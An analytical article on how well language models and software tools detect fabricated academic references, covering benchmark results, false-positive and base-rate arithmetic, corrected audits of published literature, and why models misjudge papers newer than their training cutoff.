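Letting a model search did not solve the problem of false alarms. With up to five database lookups per reference, GPT-5.1's detection rate rose from 83.7% to 96.7%, but its false positive rate also rose, from 41.1% to 47.8%. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although every database lacks some real papers. To isolate the effect of this habit, the researchers searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for each title and applied three fixed rules to the same results:

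| Rule | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if fewer than half have a match | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if none has a match | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The strictest rule misses so much because a real title still matches when the authors or venue are wrong. To catch those errors, a checker also has to compare the authors and venue.

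### How stable the results are

On 5 May, Claude Opus 4.7 had a detection rate of 75.2% and a false positive rate of 7.2%. By September, these had risen to 90.6% and 15.4%, although the model's name was the same. Kim and colleagues warn that companies can change a hosted model without renaming it, so each result describes the model only at the time of the run.

A checker's accuracy also depends on its instructions. On a sample of 150 references, shortening the instructions cut GPT-5.1's false positive rate from 58.0% to 21.2%, but also cut its detection rate from 91.4% to 72.0%. The ranking of the four models in that experiment hardly changed, so it may be more reliable than the rates, at least for these models. The newest models in the main comparison were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the results may not hold for their successors.

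### Easy and hard errors

GPT-5.1 and bibtex-updater had trouble with different errors. These are their detection rates for the 11 error types that Kim and colleagues count as the main ones. The researchers could not trace the other three types to any documented case.

| Type of error | GPT-5.1 | bibtex-updater |
|---|---|---|
| DOI that does not exist | 100% | 100% |
| Placeholder authors, such as "John Doe" | 100% | 100% |
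| Future year | 100% | 100% |
| Real DOI with other details invented | 100% | 100% |
| Invented venue | 100% | 44% |
| Entirely invented work | 93% | 100% |
| Real authors with an invented title | 89% | 100% |
| Real paper, wrong venue | 85% | 45% |
| Preprint cited as a conference paper | 74% | 68% |
| Title wrong by one or two words | 58% | 88% |
| Authors from another paper | 45% | 99% |

Swapped authors and slightly altered titles were generally the hardest types for the language models to detect. Kim and colleagues report median detection rates of 52% for swapped authors and 67% for altered titles, compared with at least 81% for every other main type. But the models varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 11% of the swapped author lists, while Opus 4.7 caught 94%.

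GPT-5.1 flagged 45% of references with swapped authors, but it also flagged 41% of correct references, so a wrong author list barely raised the chance of a flag. That false-alarm rate also makes its perfect scores on the easy types less impressive.

The planted errors may not represent real ones. In a separate test, the researchers used 341 references that ChatGPT wrote and two other researchers, Walters and Wilder, checked by hand in 2023. Bibtex-updater caught all 139 invented works, but only three of the 12 real works with wrong authors. The sample of 12 is small, but 25% is far below the 99% in the table.

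### A year that nobody could miss

The perfect scores for future years are weak evidence that a checker handles dates well. Kim and colleagues set these years five years ahead, for example to 2031, so a language model can catch them even if it is wrong about today's date. A model that assumed it was still 2024 would correctly flag 2031, but it would also flag a genuine paper from 2026, and tests with this type of error cannot detect that mistake. The checkers also had help from their instructions, which included a check of whether the year made sense and listed future dates as a possible fault.

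The test has no category for a smaller, more realistic date error in which the wrong year is already in the past, such as the 2024 date on the GPT-4.5 announcement. When the researchers converted the ChatGPT references, they left out 34 real articles whose only important error was a wrong past year, volume or page number, because none of the 14 error types fitted. The benchmark also presents each reference without the paper that cites it, so a checker cannot notice that a paper completed in March 2026 cites findings from September 2026.

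### CiteAudit

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared its own system with a commercial tool from GPTZero and six language models. The paper first appeared in February 2026, so its results predate HALLMARK's. One test set contained 2,500 references with planted errors and 3,586 correct ones from official records. The other contained 3,356 references from real manuscripts and other scholarly sources, 467 of them faulty.

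On the real references, the system caught all 467 faulty ones and wrongly flagged 100 of the 2,889 correct ones. Its accuracy was therefore 97.0%, with 100 errors in 3,356 decisions. One of the paper's tables also gives 97.0%, but the main results table gives 97.2%.

Accuracy is a poor guide here, since most of the references are correct. A program that never flagged anything would be right 86.1% of the time, which is better than any of the seven rival checkers managed. The false positive rates are more informative. They often differed greatly between the two test sets:

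| Checker | Detection rate, real set | False positive rate, planted set | False positive rate, real set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' system | 100% | 5% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 94% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 0% | 48% |
| GPTZero | 72% | about 17% | 47% |

GPT-5.2 went from no false alarms to flagging almost half of the correct references. References in real manuscripts contain abbreviations, small typing errors and missing details that official records lack, which may explain part of the increase. It cannot explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5's false alarm rate fell. The paper's text also describes that model as recognising real citations well on the planted set, but the table shows that it flagged 94% of them, so either the text or the table must be wrong.

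GPTZero caught 72.4% of the faulty references both in the set with planted errors and in the set with real ones. Shi and colleagues argue from this that their planted errors behave like real ones, but the comparison leaves out the correct references, on which GPTZero's false positive rate more than doubled from one set to the other.

The larger reservation is that the researchers tested their own system on references they had selected and labelled. To label them, they had a language model search the web, then checked its evidence by hand. Their system also searches the web, so a reference that is hard to find online could cause the same error in both the labels and the system's results. Kim and colleagues had a similar conflict of interest and did not rank their own tool. Badalova and Mayr tested no tool of their own.

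### From false positive rate to precision

None of these test sets has a realistic share of faulty references. More than half of the references in HALLMARK are faulty, compared with very few in a typical bibliography. We therefore have to recalculate precision for each setting.

Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Out of N references, bN are faulty and the checker flags dbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are correct, and it flags f(1 − b)N of those. Precision is the first group of flags divided by all the flags, and N cancels out:

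precision = db ÷ (db + f(1 − b))

Gemini 2.5 Pro has a detection rate of 47.6% and a false positive rate of 5.0%. If 2% of references were faulty, 10,000 references would include 200 faulty ones, of which the model would flag about 95 and miss about 105. It would also flag 490 of the 9,800 correct references. Its precision would be 95 ÷ 585, or about 16%, so roughly five out of six flags would be false alarms.

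Opus 4.7 would find 181 of the 200 faults but also raise 1,509 false alarms. A reviewer using it instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro would find 86 more faults and have to dismiss 1,019 more false alarms, about 12 for each extra fault. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much time the reviewer has and how much harm a missed fault would do.

The 2% is an assumption. Kim and colleagues treat it as realistic for a conference but say that published evidence pins it down only loosely. İlter's audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. With the detection and false positive rates from HALLMARK, precision would be:

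| Checker | 0.14% faulty | 2% faulty | 30% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4% | 16.3% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.8% | 10.7% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 4.0% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.2% | 2.6% | 35.7% |

The checkers rank in the same order in every column. The number of true flags per false alarm is (d ÷ f) × (b ÷ (1 − b)), where d is the detection rate, f is the false positive rate and b is the base rate. Because b is the same for every checker in a column, only d ÷ f affects the ranking. That ratio is 9.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A low false positive rate is therefore not enough. The DOI test, for example, has the lowest false positive rate, but its precision at a 2% base rate is only 9.4% because it catches so little.

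The same formula applies to the five tools in the first table. RefChecker's precision of 47% came from documents in which almost a third of the references were problematic. If 2% were problematic, its precision would be about 4%.

### What counts as a hallucinated citation

The base rate and the other measures all depend on which errors count. In four of HALLMARK's 14 error types, the cited work exists but the reference gives the wrong venue, presents a preprint as a conference paper, leaves out some of the authors, or gives a preprint both a wrong venue and a wrong year. These four types make up 139 of the 519 faulty references in the benchmark's second public test set.

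Kim and colleagues scored 20 checkers and variants on that set in three ways, with the four disputed types counted as faulty, left out, or counted as correct. In the last case, flagging a disputed type was a mistake. The scores below use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect checker and about 0 for one that guesses. The first row is a combined checker in which Sonnet 4.6 checks the references that bibtex-updater cannot settle.

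| Checker | Disputed references flagged | Score if faulty | Score if left out | Score if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bibtex-updater with Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 0.941 | 0.936 | 0.668 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 0.743 | 0.767 | 0.569 |
| Bibtex-updater | 60% | 0.738 | 0.845 | 0.688 |
| Opus 4.7 | 79% | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.573 |

If the disputed references count as correct, bibtex-updater ranks first instead of the combined checker, which flagged nearly all of them. Just leaving them out puts bibtex-updater clearly ahead of Sonnet 4.6. Leaving them out changed the rank of 12 of the 20 checkers, and counting them as correct changed the rank of 16.

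Some of the other ten types are not clear fabrications either. Kim and colleagues made them by changing a single detail of a real reference, such as its year, DOI or author list, so a reader could still find the paper from its title. They nevertheless describe all ten types as covering works that do not exist.

Conferences differ on what counts as a hallucinated reference. According to Kim and colleagues, the 2026 instructions for ICML, a leading machine learning conference, count a reference as hallucinated only if nobody can find a document with a similar title. They explicitly exclude swapped author lists, which were the hardest type for most of the language models to detect. ICLR, another leading conference, also included references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information" when it described its 2026 checks. ACL made hallucinated references grounds for rejection without defining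 them. The invented citation of Harlan and Voss, which has a real title and the wrong authors, would not count as hallucinated at ICML but might at ICLR, so flagging it could be a false alarm at ICML and a correct detection at ICLR.

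## How much of a reported fabrication rate comes from the checker?

İlter's *The 17% Gap* reported in January 2026 that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models and generative AI led to no publication that a program could find. İlter withdrew the figure in November, after a reader's question prompted a second look. The new audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%), none of which were among the 939 citations behind the original figure.

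The first audit used text extracted from PDFs. A program picked out what looked like citations and tested any DOI or arXiv number it found. If there was no working identifier, it searched two indexes for the title. If the closest match was less than 50% similar, the program labelled the citation a "phantom". İlter then sorted the phantoms into three groups: "broken links", whose DOI did not work; "ghosts", whose closest match was below 25%; and "syntax errors", whose closest match was between 25% and 50%.

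For the re-audit, İlter read the bibliographies from the files that the papers' authors had typeset them from, and traced every original citation to its entry there. The phantoms turned out as follows:

| Original label | Citations | Verified real works | Other outcomes | No such reference in the paper | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 737 | 518 | 53 | 166 | 0 |
| Broken link | 154 | 121 | 13 | 20 | 0 |
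| Ghost | 48 | 13 | 13 | 22 | 0 |
| Total | 939 | 652 | 79 | 208 | 0 |

İlter individually reviewed 37 of the references counted as "other outcomes". The other 42 were real works with a metadata error, web pages and similar sources, or references that were not checked.

The first version already attributed the 737 syntax errors to garbled PDF text but still counted them in the 17.0%. Leaving them out would have cut the rate to 3.7%, which was still far too high because the ghosts, which İlter had described as pure hallucinations, included no fabrications either.

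### How real references became phantoms

Most of the broken links came from a search pattern that could not detect where a DOI ends. DOIs can contain letters, dots and slashes, so the pattern accepted all of these. When the PDF extraction lost the space after a DOI, the program included the next words in it. In one case, it tried to look up 10.1145/3544548.3581340 with "URL" and a web address attached to the end. The lookup failed, and the program recorded the identifier as hallucinated. Of the 154 broken links, 116 had extra text of this kind and 33 had lost their endings. The other five looked like complete arXiv DOIs. Their records were marked "confirmed hallucination", but the code İlter archived cannot reproduce that result.

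Another 208 phantoms matched nothing in the bibliographies. İlter thinks they were pieces of tables, captions and broken lines that the program mistook for citations. The same fault affected the rest of the audit, including citations labelled as valid. In total, 920 of the 5,514 supposed citations (16.7%) had no counterpart in the source files.

The program also missed many real references. It extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, so all 5,514 came from the other 34. The 16 papers contain 3,079 references, about a third of the total, including nine of the 13 fabricated ones. İlter's statistics for individual papers had counted each of the 16 as having a phantom rate of zero, as if the program had checked their references and found them all to be real. The other four fabrications were in papers that the program did read, but none of its 5,514 citations corresponds to them, so it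 detected none of the 13.

Two of the original conclusions depended on these data. İlter had found no trend over what the paper described as 16 months, and took this as a sign that AI-assisted writing and human checking had reached an equilibrium. But the papers in the data spanned about four and a half months, and the trend line tracked the program's mistakes.

İlter had also argued that 17.0% was a lower bound, because the program had labeled another 1,780 citations "unknown". If 30% of those were phantoms, the rate would be 26.7%. In the re-audit, 1,172 of the unknowns were verified as real works and 510 were not references. None of the remaining 98 was fabricated.

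### How firm is the 0.14%?

The re-audit also has weaknesses. İlter reviewed the 326 doubtful references starting from a language model's draft verdicts, and no second person checked the review. For 280 of them, İlter relied on the record the program had found and on general knowledge of the literature, without a separate search. Some databases refused or slowed down automated queries, and four references remained unresolved.

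The method probably undercounts fabricated references, because İlter counted only those with evidence of fabrication and the first automatic pass accepted a matching title without comparing the authors. The sample is also small for such a rare fault. If the references were independent, 13 fabrications in 9,012 references would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25%. The real uncertainty is greater because the fabrications cluster in a few papers, so a different set of 50 surveys could easily have contained many more or none.

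None of this makes the original figure of 17% plausible, because İlter would have had to miss more than 1,500 fabricated references among the 9,012.

Extraction errors like these can affect any audit that reads PDFs, because they produce failed identifiers and unmatched titles, which are also signs of fabrication. İlter recommends using source files where they exist, reporting extraction failures separately, and checking a sample of flags by hand before publishing a rate. *Testing Our Foundations* shows how much checking by hand can matter. It found 239 references to computing-education venues with no title match, and treated them only as candidates for a manual search. It identified 30 fabricated references from all sources. Even if all 30 had come from those 239, seven out of eight unmatched references would not have been proven fabrications.

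### Rare faults and common false alarms

A much better checker than İlter's first one can still give a misleading rate. Suppose a checker detects 90% of fabricated references and wrongly flags only 1% of correct ones, which would be an excellent result on the benchmarks. In 10,000 references with İlter's rate of 0.14%, about 14 are fabricated, and the checker flags about 13 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 9,986 correct references. Reporting all 113 flags as fabrications would give a rate of 1.13%, about eight times the true one.

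Missing a tenth of the fabrications lowers the apparent rate by a tenth of the true rate, while the 1% false alarm rate raises it by more than seven times the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem for online content that breaks a platform's rules. When such content is rare, the false positive rate accounts for most of the bias, because its effect is divided by the base rate.

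In principle, we can correct for this. Let p be the share of references that the checker flags, and let b, d and f again be the base rate, detection rate and false positive rate. Then

p = db + f(1 − b).

Solving for b gives

b = (p − f) ÷ (d − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for labels assigned by a language model. In the example, it gives (0.0113 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01), or 0.15%, which is correct apart from rounding.

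The difficulty is that the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the checker raises the same 113 flags but we have its false positive rate slightly wrong, the answer changes a great deal:

| Assumed false positive rate | Corrected fabrication rate |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.37% |
| 0.9% | 0.26% |
| 1.0% | 0.15% |
| 1.1% | 0.03% |
| 1.2% | Below zero |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point nearly doubles the estimate or removes most of it. The detection rate matters much less, since assuming 80% instead of 90% raises the estimate only from 0.15% to 0.16%.

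Few tests could measure a false positive rate that precisely. If a checker wrongly flags five of 500 correct references, the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from 0.4% to 2.3%, which covers every row of the table and more. Narrowing the interval to roughly 0.1 percentage points either way would take about 38,000 references known to be correct.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often two reviewers of a paper make similar comments. GPT-5.4 compared 65,704 pairs of comments. On a test set of 164 pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched three of the 94 others, a false positive rate of 3.2%. If GPT-5.4 judges fewer than 3.2% of a group of pairs to be similar, the formula gives a negative number, which the researchers replace with zero. They allow for the small test set by recalculating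 the estimate 10,000 times with randomly varied error rates, but they have to assume that the error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs.

That assumption would be risky for references, because GPT-5.2's false positive rate differed so much between Shi and colleagues' two test sets. Auditors therefore can't use a rate measured on clean database records to correct an audit of real manuscripts.

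*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, considers a corrected count meaningless at a prevalence of about one in a thousand unless the classifier makes almost no false alarms. It therefore applies the correction only to reports that an earlier search had already picked out, where true cases are far more common. Someone auditing references can similarly check a sample of the flagged ones by hand. This directly measures what share of them are truly fabricated, without requiring the false positive rate.

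### Filtering the flags

Two audits from May 2026 deal with checker error in different ways. Each covers about 2.5 million papers and more than 100 million references.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published their audit as a letter in *The Lancet*. It used PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, and covered January 2023 to February 2026. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that they extracted 125.6 million references and kept 97.1 million, leaving out the 23% that had no PubMed number. That number is the identifier used by the main index of medical research.

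According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the program next compared each reference with the record that its number led to, and ran the mismatches through a series of filters to remove false alarms. It then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the rest. The researchers counted a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of them, and as an ordinary error if it appeared under another number.

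The analysis found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to both CIDRAP and a 2026 statement from a co-author's university, the University of Eastern Finland. That is about one reference in 24,000. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the number of fabricated references as 4,406, apparently with two digits swapped.

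The researchers put their system's precision at 91%. If this applies to the final list, about 3,680 of the 4,046 flagged references are fabrications and 360 are false alarms, a false positive rate of about one in 270,000 correct references. No ordinary test set could have measured a rate that low in advance, but checking the flagged references by hand can show that the filters worked.

The researchers did not measure how many fabrications the filters removed or the program never flagged. Practical Neurology lists this among the letter's limitations. The number of real fabrications is the number of flags multiplied by precision and divided by the detection rate. If the system caught half of the fabrications, there would be about 7,400 among the references it checked, and if it caught a tenth, about 37,000.

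The trend is more certain than the total. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. A checker with constant error rates could not produce a tenfold rise by itself. But the increase does not prove that language models were responsible. The researchers also mention other possible causes, including paper mills (businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts) and changes in which journals the archive includes.

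Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at the medical review publisher Cochrane, told Retraction Watch that the findings were serious but that the letter gave too little detail about its methods. She noted that the researchers had validated their AI system on 500 records. Her confidence in the findings depends more on how they designed and tested the system than on the headline number. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the analysis "simplistic" because it does not separate references that a paper's conclusions depend on from incidental ones. This is a fair point about how much harm the fabrications do, but it doesn't affect the count.

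In a comment below the article, a reader reported clicking the journal's Google Scholar links for the letter's own ten references and getting no results for two of them. Nobody suggested that those two were fabricated. A failed search often means only that the search went wrong, which is why the audit needed several databases.

### Subtracting the years before ChatGPT

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often references had no match before language models were in wide use, and treated any later increase as fabrication. It did not try to decide which individual references were fabricated. (This is not the Zhao who asked language models for references within a range of years.)

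The researchers collected 111 million references from PubMed Central and the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences). A program looked up each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and matched 95.1% of them. GPT-4o-mini then removed references to news articles, reports and other non-academic sources, and re-extracted badly parsed titles. This left 1.54% unmatched, which the researchers searched for in Google Scholar.

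Some references still had no match, but that had also been true in 2020. The share remained fairly steady until late 2022 and then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025, the excess over the level of November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, was as follows:

| Archive | Excess unmatched references | Estimated number in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
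| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The researchers estimate 146,932 fabricated references across the four archives for all of 2025. This is partly a forecast, because their data end in August and they filled in the remaining months by fitting an exponential curve to the monthly counts.

The method is closely related to the Rogan–Gladen correction. If there were no AI-fabricated references before ChatGPT, every unmatched reference from that period was a false alarm, so the unmatched rate was f. Subtracting f from a later unmatched rate, p, gives p − f, the numerator of the formula. Because the baseline comes from millions of references, chance has little effect on it. The researchers do not divide by d − f, so their estimate is too low if the checker misses some fabrications.

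The checker misses some fabricated references. It compares only titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. It also accepts a work that Google Scholar lists only as a citation if at least three papers cite it, so a fabricated reference could pass once enough authors had copied it. It leaves out the 18.2% of references that had no title. For these reasons, the researchers consider their figures a lower bound.

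But the figures are a lower bound only if the false positive rate has not risen since 2022. A rise of a tenth of a percentage point would account for almost half of the bioRxiv estimate. The rate could have risen if authors began to cite more very recent works that the indexes had not yet added, or more works from venues that the indexes cover badly. The researchers partly guard against the second possibility by comparing references from the same venue over time. They also repeated the SSRN analysis with only social science papers, because the server had begun receiving many papers from other fields, and found a similar rise.

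PDF extraction could also shift the baseline. The researchers read about 31 million of their arXiv references from source files and 13 million from PDFs. *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* compares the two methods on 2,201 papers and concludes that the choice makes no material difference. But 6.5% of the combined references appeared in only one of the two lists, many times the 0.39% the researchers were trying to measure. Subtracting the baseline removes this error if it stays constant, but not if the share of papers read from PDFs changes.

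The best evidence for the estimates is a manual check. Eight students searched for 100 unmatched references from each archive, all from the third quarter of 2025, without using language models. In all four archives, the share they judged fabricated was consistent with the share implied by the baseline. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the check rules out a large rise in false alarms but not a modest one.

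Zhao and colleagues also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. They estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there.

### Why the two totals are so far apart

Both audits found that fabrication rose sharply from mid-2024, but their figures differ greatly. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025 alone, while Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 in the same archive over more than three years. Badalova and Mayr, who compare the audits, note that neither proves that a language model produced any particular reference.

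False alarms can't explain much of this gap. At 91% precision, removing them would reduce the smaller total only slightly. If the larger estimate were mostly false alarms, the students would have judged many more of the unmatched references real.

The references that Topaz and colleagues left out are a more likely explanation. A fabricated reference has no PubMed number of its own, so it could enter their audit only if it carried another paper's number. Another commenter on the Retraction Watch article suspects that the most blatant fabrications are among the 28.5 million references without a number. The commenter adds that publishers' software, rather than the authors, probably attached the wrong numbers to many of the fabrications the audit found.

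A rough calculation shows this is plausible. The excluded references amount to about 760,000 a month. If 1.1% of those from August 2025 were fabricated, they would account for all 8,140. Someone could test this by drawing 1,000 references without PubMed numbers from that month's papers and searching for each by hand. If the explanation is right, about 11 of them would be fabricated.

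## Why do language models reject papers newer than their training data?

A checker's false positive rate can also depend on how recent the references are, especially if the checker is a language model working from memory. The model learns about publications from its training data, which contains little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff. It therefore has no memory of either a real paper published after that date or an invented one.

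Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, gave language models without web access the titles of 60 real papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 20 invented titles, and asked whether they had seen each paper. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of the real papers and Claude Fable 5.2 recognised 24. Neither recognised any of the invented ones.

Opus 5.5 recognised none of the invented titles, so recognition was good evidence that a paper existed. But it also failed to recognise 53% of the real titles, so an unrecognised title was only weak evidence that the paper was invented. If 2% of titles were invented and a checker flagged every title that Opus 5.5 did not recognise, only about 4% of the flagged titles would be invented. For papers published after the cutoff, flagging would be no better than picking titles at random. Recognition can also be false, since the older Opus 4.6 claimed to recognise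 papers that first appeared online months after its release.

The right answer for an unfamiliar paper is "I don't know", and models sometimes give it. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), researchers asked a model for the publication status of finance papers, none of which had been published before its cutoff. Given only the titles, it answered that it did not know for 96% of them. But when asked whether an unfamiliar reference is genuine or fabricated, many models answer that it is fabricated.

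### Misjudging today's date

A model may also assume that the present is close to its training cutoff, so anything later looks like fiction or a mistake. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 shortly before its release. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model had training data only through 2024 and no internet connection at first. When Karpathy said the year was 2025, it accused him of trickery. It accepted the date once it was online. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that it described itself as suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock".

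Other users had similar trouble. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that when its writer asked the same model to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI, the model called the text "a purely fictional scenario" in its reasoning summary. *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (Earp, 2026) describes a January 2026 exchange in which Earp asked ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan politician María Corina Machado had won the prize. The model made a false claim about recent history and stood by it.

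Stating the date in the instructions may only partly help. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared how likely different verbs were to come next. They defined a model's implied current year as the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" became more likely than "was" or "were". Across 13 models without instruction training, the implied year differed from the training cutoff by about ten months on average.

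The researchers then put a different current year in the instructions. When asked for the year, the models gave the new one 94.6% of the time, but their implied year matched it only 1.7% of the time. A model can therefore state the right date and still write as if it were earlier. But the experiment doesn't show that giving a checker the date is useless, because it measured verb tense rather than judgements about references, and the largest of the 13 models had only 20 billion parameters.

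### HALLMARK's recent papers

Kim and colleagues measured the effect on references with an extra set of 448. The 300 correct ones describe papers from six leading AI conferences in 2024 and 2025, and the 148 faulty ones cover all 14 of HALLMARK's error types. These are the false positive rates on the recent papers and on the older ones in the main test:

| Model | Training cutoff | 2021–2023 papers | 2024–2025 papers |
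|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | October 2025 or earlier | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 or earlier | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 22.8% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | October 2024 or earlier | 70.2% | 75.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | August 2024 or earlier | 14.6% | 76.3% |
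| Mistral Large | Mid-2025 or earlier | 25.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | June 2025 | 53.3% | 80.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | July 2024 | 62.3% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | June 2025 or earlier | 55.1% | 88.7% |

Eight of the twelve models wrongly flagged more than half of the recent papers. Most models caught more faulty references than before, mainly because they flagged nearly everything. GPT-5.1's detection rate rose from 83.7% to 95.8%, but if 2% of recent references were faulty, only 2.5% of those it flagged would be faulty, barely more than the 2% expected from choosing references at random.

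GPT-5.1 flagged 56.2% of the correct references from 2024 and 99.3% of those from 2025. Kim and colleagues treat both years as later than its cutoff, but the cutoff they list is September 2024. ICLR took place in May 2024 and ICML in July, so GPT-5.1's training data could have included some of the papers it flagged. That data may still have contained very little about them, because few people write about a paper in its first months.

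Cutoff dates are also approximate. Kim and colleagues had to infer six of the twelve from evidence such as release dates. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff.

### Why did the Claude models do better?

The two Claude models may have done better because their later cutoffs meant that their training data included more of the papers, or because they had memorised the DBLP records used to build the test. They could also be better calibrated, in the sense that they do not treat unfamiliarity as proof of fabrication. The available evidence is not enough to clearly distinguish between these explanations.

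A late training cutoff does not by itself keep a model from rejecting recent papers. Qwen3-235B flagged 80.9% of the recent papers, even though its cutoff of June 2025 is only a few months before the latest possible cutoffs for the Claude models.

Kim and colleagues also compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.4, whose cutoff is 11 months later. GPT-5.4 flagged 28.0% of the correct 2024 references and 56.8% of those from 2025, about half of GPT-5.1's rates. Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to familiarity with newer papers. But GPT-5.4 also flagged about half as many of the 2021–2023 papers, which came out well before either cutoff. Much of the improvement may therefore be unrelated to the cutoff.

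To separate memory from calibration, the researchers gave three models the titles and years of 150 of the real papers and asked for the authors and venue. They counted a paper as recalled if the surnames in the answer overlapped with the true list by at least half. They then compared this with the models' verdicts on the same papers:

| Model | Papers recalled | Recalled papers accepted | Other papers accepted |
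|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 91% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 87% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | None recalled | 8% |

Opus 4.7 accepted most of the papers whose authors it could not name. This suggests good calibration, although a model might recognise a title without knowing who wrote the paper. Opus 4.7 also caught 71.6% of the 148 faulty recent references. Only 58 of the 148 had errors of the easy types, so even if it caught all of those, it must have caught about half of the other 90. These included swapped authors and slightly altered titles, which are hard to detect without knowing the real paper, so memory probably played a part.

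A cleaner test would use only papers that appeared after a model's release. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that the training data can't include anything from after the release date, unless the company later updates the model or its built-in instructions.

The Claude results also varied between runs. Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 12.0% of the recent papers in early May 2026, 29% in a related sample later that month, and 18.6% of the original set in July. In the late-May sample, Sonnet still did much better than GPT-5.1, which flagged 93% of the correct references. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model from another company, flagged 36% of them, so the improvement is not unique to Claude.

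### Reminding a model of its cutoff

Kim and colleagues next added a short note to the instructions for four models. They wrote that the models' training data had a cutoff, without giving the date, and told the models to answer "uncertain" if a citation might be too recent or if they could not confidently recall the paper.

| Model | False positive rate without note | False positive rate with note | Recent references left undecided | Older references left undecided |
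|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% | 47.0% | 19.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% | 9.7% | 48.9% | 8.7% |

The false positive rates with the note cover only the references the model still judged. Of the 448 references, GPT-5.1 judged about 25 and Qwen3-235B judged one. The rates for these two models fell almost entirely because they abstained, not because they got better at recognising real papers.

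Abstaining is better than calling a genuine paper fabricated, but a person or another program must then check the reference. Qwen3-235B abstained on nearly every reference, old or recent. Sonnet 4.6 abstained on about half of the recent references but fewer than a tenth of the older ones, and its false positive rate on the rest halved. The note had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which still flagged almost half of the genuine recent papers it judged.

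### When the indexes are behind too

A bibliographic index isn't limited by the model's training cutoff, but it can also be out of date. According to Kim and colleagues, Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar take weeks to months to add new arXiv preprints. arXiv lists its own preprints immediately, but not the versions that conferences and journals later publish.

A real preprint from last week may therefore appear in only one of the four databases. A model that flags a reference after a single failed lookup, as GPT-5.1 tended to, would reject the preprint. For a very recent reference, a checker should search the site where the work supposedly appeared and record a failed database search as inconclusive. It can repeat the search a few weeks later.

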